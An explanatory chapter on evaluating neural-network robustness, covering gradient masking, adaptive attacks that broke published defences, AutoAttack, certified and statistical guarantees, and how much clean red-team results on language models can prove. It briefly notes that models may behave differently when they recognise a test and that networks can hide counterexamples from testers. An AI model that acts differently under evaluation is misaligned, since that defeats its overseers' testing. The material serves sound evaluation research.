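Gradients can also vanish because a network's scores are too large. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the scores for three classes are 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct, then p is 0.84 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest, but p then differs from 1 by only about e^−200. The computer rounds that difference to zero, so the gradient becomes zero.

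Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD was ineffective against a published CIFAR-10 defence because almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack work much better. They proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It subtracts the highest wrong-class score from the correct class's score, divides the result by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates it. If the correct class has the highest score, the loss is −2/3 both for the scores 3, 1 and 0 and for 300, 100 and 0.

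### The CLEVER score

Gradient masking also affects methods that don't search for counterexamples. In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image is from its nearest counterexample. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and no change of size d can alter that margin by more than L·d, no counterexample lies within distance m/L.

L is usually too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It measures the gradient at batches of random points around the image and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as the estimate.

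On the two-unit network, the score m/L can be exact. At the point (0.9, 0.5), f is 0.1. Wherever a unit is on, changing both inputs by up to d changes f by at most 2d, so L is 2 and m/L is 0.1/2 = 0.05. The nearest failure, at (0.95, 0.5), is also 0.05 away. But on the rounded version every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of L is zero too. The score then rises to the largest value the method allows, although the nearest failure is still 0.05 away.

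Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018, also using a network that contains a staircase function. He argued that security requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample, whereas an attack gives an upper bound and CLEVER only estimates a lower bound. Weng and colleagues replied that their theory doesn't cover staircase functions, because it assumes a function without jumps. They also used BPDA to extend CLEVER to networks whose input transformations have no useful gradient.

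The reply deals with the staircase if the tester knows it is there. The estimate is still not a guarantee, because random points can miss a small, steep region. Missing one can make the score too high, so the network looks safer than it is.

### Broken defences

Researchers have repeatedly published defences that seemed to work only because the attacks were too weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some masked them with operations such as rounding, others with randomness that changed the gradient's direction on every run, and others with computations so long that the gradients vanished or exploded. The researchers designed attacks to get around these obstacles and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

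An *adaptive attack* is one that someone designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. By 2020 many developers were trying such attacks on their own defences before publishing. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then took thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. They had to study each defence, work out which part made the search fail, and design an attack to deal with it, because they found no single attack that worked on all thirteen.

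One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its local slope is a poor predictor of the wider trend. RobustBench lists one network with this defence at 18.50% accuracy under its standard attacks, and at 7.40% when one of these attacks is run with 30 restarts. For a different network with the same defence, it cites an adaptive evaluation that lowered the accuracy to 0.16%.

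Defences for language models have followed a similar pattern. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the recent defences they tested.

*Adversarial training* has held up much better. It runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the network to classify the resulting images correctly. In 2020, Croce and Hein described it as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Almost all the strongest networks on RobustBench use some form of it.

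### AutoAttack

After so many failures, a developer's own test of a new defence was weak evidence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they combined four attacks into an ensemble called *AutoAttack*:

| Attack | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the scale-free loss | The same, aiming at one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
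| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Changes square patches at random and keeps changes that help, without gradients | 5,000 runs of the network |

The results of ordinary PGD depend heavily on the step size, so APGD (Auto-PGD) adjusts it during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε so that it can search the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

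The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the scale-free loss as well lowered it to 48.53%.

Square Attack never computes a gradient, so it can find adversarial examples for networks whose gradients are useless. On the rounded two-unit network, for example, it can make progress by comparing outputs on different steps of the staircase.

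Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all cases but one, a version that used slightly more computation found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. Some of the papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for every new defence, and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

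### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended classifiers. It accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop for each input. Its maintainers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that anyone has reported next to the AutoAttack result. The two figures are usually equal or nearly so. The exceptions are instructive, especially when a developer has added a component to a network that was already on the leaderboard. In each of the following cases the component seemed to improve on the original network until someone used a stronger attack:

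| Network and added component | Original network, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 with a neural differential equation | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

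*MeanSparse* (2024) presented 75.28% as a new record for CIFAR-10. The method replaces values inside the network with their average when they are close to it. This creates flat regions like the steps of a staircase, and APGD with BPDA was enough to remove the apparent gain. RobustBench attributes the lower figure for CIFAR-100 to the same combination.

The network with the differential equation lost even more, about seven points. For this network, the testers ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. This avoids any gradient masking in the new component, because the attack doesn't use that component's gradients.

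The final figures in the table are all below those of the original networks, so there is no longer evidence that the components made the networks more robust. This doesn't prove that the components made them less robust, since every figure is only an upper bound and the original networks may not have been tested with equally inventive attacks.

Old figures are also still in use. In *VanillaBench*, a survey of 186 networks from RobustBench, Bunzel (2026) still calls the first network in the table the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. By the best known results, it ranks second to the network without MeanSparse.

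### The gap between attacks and proofs

Since attacks give an upper bound and verifiers give a lower one, running both on the same network brackets its true robust accuracy. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value (ℓ∞):

| Network | Accuracy on unmodified images | Under AutoAttack (upper bound) | Certified (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of RobustBench, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |
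| De Palma's adversarially trained network | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% of the first 500 images |
| De Palma's network with certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% of the first 500 images |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not reported | 40.39% |

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, a form of certified training. AD-CERT trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained one while keeping its interval bounds tight. In the paper's comparison, it has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network at this ε. SortNet uses an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, which makes its robustness easier to prove.

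The true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network on the test images is between 35.84% and 36.69%. Better attacks and verifiers could only narrow this range. Estimates for new images from the same source also have sampling error.

For adversarially trained networks, the range between the verifier's lower bound on robustness and the attack's upper bound can be so wide that it is almost useless. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per image, and it proved none of the first 500 robust. AutoAttack failed to break 41.62% of the test images. The true share of robust images could be close to 41.62%, if the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it, or much lower, if AutoAttack missed many counterexamples.

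Both networks in De Palma's comparison have the same seven-layer design, so the difference is due to training. Certified training makes proofs possible, but it also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 78.16% to 55.13%. A classifier that gets almost half of unmodified images wrong has little practical use, even if its remaining answers come with a proof. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, but by less. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unmodified images, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary network.

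The 33-point difference between RobustBench's 73.71% and SortNet's 40.39% needs a separate interpretation, because the two figures belong to different networks. Together they bracket the best true robust accuracy that any of these networks has. It is at least 40.39%, because there is a proof that SortNet achieves that, and at most 73.71%, because attacks have brought every other network on the leaderboard below that level. (De Palma notes that extra generated training data can improve networks like SortNet, so the lower figure may not be the best available.)

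The upper figure has also risen much faster. On RobustBench, a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018 has an empirical accuracy of 44.04%, almost 30 points below the leading network, which dates from 2024. A network from 2020 with certified training had a provable accuracy of 32.24%, 3.6 points below AD-CERT in 2026. Some of the progress in empirical accuracy may turn out to be illusory, but nobody has found attacks that show this in the roughly two years that the leading networks have been available for testing.

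### When a failed attack is good evidence

A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, but some failures are much more informative than others. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist recommends using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds of attack, and checking that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would barely change the result.

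Restarts protect against an unlucky starting point. If one run finds an existing counterexample with probability p, then k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. Five runs are plenty when p is 75%, as on the two-unit network, but when p is one in a thousand, a thousand runs still miss the counterexample 37% of the time. The tester doesn't know p, and it is zero for ordinary PGD on the rounded network, so even with many restarts the tester still needs an attack that suits the network.

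Some simple checks can show that an attack is malfunctioning. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On a balanced test set with ten classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right in the worst case, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 40% is not working properly. An attack of many small steps should also do at least as well as a single large step. And if an attack without gradients breaks images that a gradient attack could not, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, includes a version of this last check, with a discrepancy threshold of 0.15.

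Passing these checks rules out some common mistakes, but a defence can pass them all and still have a weakness that only an adaptive attack would find. Developers have little incentive to break their own defence, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that even sincere attempts can miss such weaknesses. A defence that several independent teams have studied and failed to break deserves more trust than one that has only survived AutoAttack.

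Verifiers can measure how much attacks miss, and for some networks it is very little. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, the AD-CERT network has an accuracy of 98.55% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 98.53%, so AutoAttack missed counterexamples for at most two images in 10,000. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it missed them for at most 85 in 10,000.

This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. Certified training keeps a network's bounds tight, which may also make the network easier to attack. Someone who sets out to fool the tester can hide counterexamples from even very strong attacks, as was done in the SoundnessBench networks. Ordinary training probably doesn't hide counterexamples this well, so a failed attack is better evidence of robustness when the network comes from a trusted developer than when it comes from a supplier who wants it to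 pass.

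## Tests that carry a statistical guarantee

Random tests can put an upper limit on how common counterexamples are, which a failed attack cannot do. Suppose a tester draws 5,000 random changes to an image, all within the allowed distance, and the network's answer stays the same every time. If one change in a thousand altered the answer, the chance that all 5,000 draws missed such changes would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. The tester can therefore claim, with more than 99% confidence, that fewer than one change in a thousand alters the answer.

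A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on the probability of failure that holds with a stated confidence over the random choice of tests. The bound follows from a proof, but the tester only has to run the network. Unlike a sound verifier's proof, the bound can be wrong if the random tests happen to be unrepresentative, and it limits the share of failures without ruling them out.

### Few failures and no failures

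The *probabilistic robustness* of a network at an input is the probability that a random change, drawn from a stated distribution, leaves the network's answer correct. Local robustness is a far stronger property, because it requires that no allowed change alters the answer. For the small greyscale image with 10^374 possible versions, a failure rate of one in a thousand would still leave 10^371 counterexamples.

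A bound on the share of harmful changes is therefore useful when the changes come from sensor noise or dust on a lens, but not when an attacker chooses them, because an attacker needs only one. On the linear classifier with 784 weights, fewer than one random change in 10^11 altered the class, but an attacker could find such a change in a single step.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 networks. The results below are for one architecture on CIFAR-10, with uniform random changes and pixel values running from 0 to 1.

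| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Answer stays correct under random changes of up to 0.03 | The same, up to 0.1 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 46.34% |

The two columns for random changes cover only images that the network classifies correctly. With random changes of up to 0.03, the last two networks differ by half a percentage point, so a tester who used only small random changes would hardly notice that one of them has no resistance to attack. Adversarial training improved robustness to both random changes and attacks, whereas training with noise improved only robustness to random changes.

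The figures also depend on the distribution of the changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced uniform noise with Gaussian noise at the 0.1 setting, the standard network's figure fell from 61.65% to 44.2%. The right distribution is often unknown in practice, so *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimate.

### How PROVERO decides when to stop

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduced PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the share p of failing inputs is acceptably small. The tester chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "Yes" if p is at most θ and "No" if p is above θ + η. Between these values it may return either.

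The tolerance is necessary because the number of tests needed to tell two shares apart grows without limit as they get closer. It also weakens a "Yes", which is evidence only against shares above θ + η. With θ and η both at 0.001, a "Yes" is still compatible with one change in 500 altering the class.

PROVERO's basic step separates two hypotheses, p ≤ a and p > b, where a is smaller than b. It runs

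N = ln(1/δ)·(√(3a) + √(2b))²/(b − a)²

random tests and compares the observed share of failures with a cutoff between a and b. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which are relatives of Hoeffding's bound that take account of how small p is. At δ = 0.01, separating 5% from 10% takes about 1,300 tests, while separating 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first:

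1. Test the gap from 0 to θ. If the observed share is below the cutoff, return "Yes".
2. Otherwise, test the gap from θ + η to 1. If the observed share is above the cutoff, return "No".
3. Otherwise, halve both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeat.
4. Once both gaps have shrunk to η, run a final test between θ and θ + η.

Each check could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of checks it might make. That number grows only with the logarithm of 1/η and is about 19 for θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, so this precaution adds little computation.

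Baluta and colleagues give an example with those settings, δ = 0.01 and a true failure share of 30%. PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 tests, whereas a plan that fixes the number of tests in advance needs more than 55 million by their calculation. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because a fixed plan based on Hoeffding's bound would need only about 9.2 million tests. The savings disappear when p is very close to the threshold.

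As with Hoeffding's bound, the number of tests PROVERO needs does not depend on the size of the network. PROVERO requires only that the draws are independent and that the network keeps no state between runs.

Baluta and colleagues call their method sound because it errs with probability at most δ, which is a weaker definition than the one used so far. The guarantee covers only a single run. If p is above θ + η and δ = 0.01, a supplier who repeats the test with fresh random inputs could have an even chance of getting a wrong "Yes" within 69 runs.

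### What PROVERO settled in 2020

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They compared it with ERAN, which they regarded as the most scalable sound verifier of the time. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO needed roughly 640,000 to 750,000 tests per image on three of them, which took about half an hour at three milliseconds per test.

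On the digit classifiers, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images when each pixel could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO returned "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of the cases where ERAN was inconclusive, but it checks a weaker property. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, a "Yes" could still be correct if up to 0.11% of the changes altered the class, whereas a proof from ERAN would rule out any such change.

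Verifiers have also improved since then. Two of the five ImageNet networks belong to the same family as VGGNet16, which α,β-CROWN handled without difficulty in the 2026 competition.

Baluta and colleagues also proposed using PROVERO to compare networks. For each image, they found the largest ε at which PROVERO still certified a low share of failures, and compared it with the smallest change an attack needed. The average correlation was 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for another gradient attack. This supports using the measure to rank networks, but the two distances can be very different. On the linear classifier with 784 weights, the correlation would be perfect because both distances are proportional to the margin. Yet random changes would have to be about 16 times as large as the attacker's before one in a thousand succeeded.

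A more recent method, *BaB-prob* (2025), checks whether a network's answer stays correct under Gaussian noise with at least a required probability. It applies branch and bound to the network's units and estimates the probabilities it needs from random samples. Its confidence exceeds 99.99% on nearly all the problems tested. Unlike PROVERO, it needs the network's weights, and its computation depends on the network's structure.

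### Randomized smoothing

PROVERO does not rule out rare counterexamples. *Randomized smoothing* can rule them out within a certain distance, but only by replacing the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this technique, which other researchers had introduced shortly before.

Any classifier f, called the base classifier, can be turned into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, so g in effect takes a majority vote over noisy copies of x. The guarantee uses the ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

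If the leading class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns that class for every image within distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. We know only that f gave the leading class to a share p of the original cloud. The worst possible f, which leaves the leading class with the smallest share after the move, divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so the leading class's share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

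Smoothing also makes hidden spikes like the one added to the two-unit network harmless. A narrow spike in f affects very few of the noisy copies, so it barely changes the vote.

### Why large radii need so many samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a radius that is too large is at most α.

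In the best case, all n copies get the same class. If the true probability of that class is p, this happens with probability p^n. A tester can reject every p for which p^n is below α, which leaves p ≥ α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ.

| Noisy copies, all with the same class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
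| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Even if f gave the same class to every possible image, so that the true radius was infinite, 100,000 copies could not certify more than 3.81σ. Ten times as many copies reduce the possible share of dissenting votes by a factor of ten. But that share has to shrink roughly like exp(−R²/(2σ²)) as R grows. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues round the figure for 4σ to about 100,000.)

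Reducing the chance of error takes far fewer extra copies. Doubling the number of copies is enough to lower α from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes another method meant to reduce the number of samples. It stops sampling once there is enough evidence to decide whether a chosen radius holds, much as PROVERO stops early when p is far from its threshold.

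Increasing σ raises the radius for any given p, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report this trade-off on ImageNet:

| Certified distance (ℓ2) | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

A distance of 1 is enough to change 100 pixel values by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 of them by 8.

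### A guarantee for a different classifier

The certificate applies to g, and f may still have counterexamples very close to x. Anyone who certifies g and then deploys f to save time loses the guarantee.

Deploying g means taking a vote on every input. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs of the base network per prediction, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, while issuing a certificate took 110 seconds. With 100 votes, the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the result was too close. With 10,000, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who cannot change g's answer within the certified radius may still bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains, which could also be a failure for a self-driving car.

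The base classifier also has to recognise noisy images, which it does not learn to do in ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. A newer approach cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then passes the result to an existing classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately and so produces images unlike the classifier's training images. They trained the classifier on the most harmful of these errors and report the best certified accuracies so far on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

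*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports even larger gains for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 its method has a certified accuracy of 86.1% at a distance of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method. The new method is also nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, but it calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. Unless a proof bounds the error of that approximation, these percentages are estimates and don't carry the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues.

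Certificates based on few samples can greatly understate robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 samples per input and found that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to the small number of samples, but weak attacks may explain part of it, since the researchers designed the attacks against a different model and then transferred them.

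### Does a probabilistic bound count as verification?

On a strict view, a statistical guarantee is not enough, because a verifier should never declare an unsafe network safe. The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* calls unsound verification "never acceptable", but it also lists randomized smoothing as a form of verification with a weaker guarantee. At α = 0.001, a tester who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates.

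The risk of unlucky samples is a fairly weak objection to these tests, since doubling the number of samples can reduce it a thousandfold. Software bugs are probably a greater danger, and sound verifiers have them too, as the false proofs from Marabou and α,β-CROWN showed.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid sampling error entirely by building networks whose outputs provably cannot change faster than their inputs. The limit on the slope, which CLEVER has to estimate from random points, is then known in advance. They scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. But the method requires a special architecture trained from scratch, whereas smoothing can use any classifier that copes with noise.

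A more serious objection is that a network can pass the test and still fail on a small share of inputs. This applies to PROVERO but not to smoothing, whose certificate covers every change within the radius. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, reply that worst-case robustness is the wrong standard for networks that face no adversary, because their inputs come from some real-world distribution and a failure on an input that almost never occurs may be acceptable. They also consider local robustness too weak, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of images that someone happened to choose.

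Their own definition covers the whole input distribution. If two randomly drawn inputs are close together, then with probability at least 1 − ε their outputs must differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. In a companion paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso add that training is itself random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every possible input.

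The argument from real-world inputs is convincing for noise, weather and wear. Engineers already accept small failure rates in other components, and a proof about inputs that never occur adds nothing to safety. The argument from random training is weaker. It explains why networks will probably fail a worst-case requirement, but a bank that expects forged cheques still needs that requirement.

Mangal and colleagues limit their proposal to settings without an opponent, and it still requires knowing the input distribution. They suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. The resulting bound holds for that substitute but may be badly wrong for the inputs the network receives in use.

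The 2019 paper also acknowledges that measuring very rare failures would take too many random tests to be practical. It proposes an algorithm that first analyses the weights to find regions that contain every possible violation, then concentrates its samples there. The paper reports no experiments with this algorithm.

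## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A deployed language model may answer billions of queries a day, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per query can happen every day. Random tests rarely find such failures, so testers first need to work out how much they can conclude from finding none.

### The rule of three

If each test independently fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). When p is 3/n or more, this chance is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. A tester who claims that p is below 3/n whenever all n tests pass will therefore be wrong at most 5% of the time. This is called the *rule of three*. For example, a thousand passes support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of inputs fail.

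The rule works for any network, under the same four assumptions as Hoeffding's bound. At 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n, and at 99.9999% it is 13.8/n. One failure in the n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. Passing all n tests does not establish that p is below 1/n, because a network with p = 1/n passes them all 37% of the time.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 342 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. (Developers of self-driving cars face the same arithmetic in miles.)

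In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli used calculations like this to argue that testing cannot establish such figures for software. They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate it to 10^−9. But nobody has failure data at such low rates to check the curve against.

A second approach is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. If two programs each fail with probability 10^−5 per hour and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10^−10. If just one failure in a thousand is common to both, that probability rises to about 10^−8. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and demonstrating that two programs almost never fail together would take about as much testing as demonstrating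 the original claim.

A simulator can speed up testing. A thousand machines, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. The result carries over to the real world only if the simulator includes dangerous situations that occur once in a billion hours and gets their frequency right.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what someone should believe after t hours without a failure. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). If every λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, averaging over λ gives the system a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, it therefore has an even chance of surviving another 10,000 hours, far fewer than a billion.

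Other evidence, such as experience with similar systems or a proof about part of the design, can make low failure rates more plausible before testing starts. Let d be the prior probability that the system has any fault. In the worst case, a faulty system has the failure rate λ that maximizes λe^(−λt), which is λ = 1/t. If d is small, the expected failure rate after t hours without a failure is then about d/(2.7t). Getting this down to 10^−9 per hour with 10,000 hours of testing requires d to be below 0.000027. The other evidence would therefore have to make the engineers 99.997% sure that the system had no faults before they ran the first test.

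That may be conceivable for a small program with a complete specification. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that such arguments apply to machine learning, because learned models lack complete specifications and their failures are too easy to find. Their doubt seems justified for image classifiers and language models, for which d is practically 1.

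### What a clean red-team result is worth

Developers of language models usually have much less ambitious targets than 10^−9. In *red teaming*, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If they find none, developers may cite that result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change one's confidence that the system is safe.

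Kaur compares two hypotheses. An unsafe model gives a harmful response to a share p of prompts, and a safe one to half that share. The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between the hypotheses within a fixed testing budget. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

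At a harm rate of 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by about 0.995, and 458 clean prompts reduce them tenfold. The number of prompts grows in inverse proportion to p:

| Reduction in the odds | Prompts at p = 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

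Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If the harm rate that counts as unsafe is below about 1.4 × 10^−5, even a clean result on all of them cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. This boundary depends on Kaur defining "safe" as half the unsafe rate. If a safe model never gave a harmful response, the boundary would be about 0.7 × 10^−5. The rule of three gives a similar limit, since 100,000 clean prompts can only bound the rate at 3 × 10^−5.

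Kaur finds that, at a 1% harm rate, getting no harmful responses to 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong evidence as getting one. Both results are evidence that the model is safe in Kaur's sense, because an unsafe model would be expected to give about five harmful responses and a safe one between two and three. Below a rate of about 0.13%, one harmful response is the stronger evidence, and it suggests that the model is unsafe. A harmful response also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean responses can disprove.

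### Discrimination matters more than attack success

Skilled testers don't just work through a fixed list of prompts. They run a campaign, using each reply to choose the next prompt. Let q1 be the probability that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it "succeeds" against a safe one, perhaps because a judge scores harmless text as harmful. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

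| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | A failed campaign multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1/9 |
| 90% | 85% | 2/3 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against unsafe models. If the first campaign fails, that is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the third fails, that gives no evidence about whether the model is safe, because the failure is equally likely with safe and unsafe models. Developers who report an attack's success rate should therefore also report how often it fails against safe models.

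Both rates are hard to measure. To estimate q1, testers need a model that definitely has the dangerous capability. The estimate will be too high if the target model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Estimating q0 requires a model known to be safe. A campaign also counts as a single trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

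### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur also calculated that, at a harm rate of 1%, none of eight widely used test suites had an 80% chance of detecting that one model was half as harmful as another. The chances ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

Certifying a single model takes fewer prompts than comparing two. If a model must give no harmful responses to 299 prompts to pass, one with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. For a harm rate of 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites contains. A model with this harm rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

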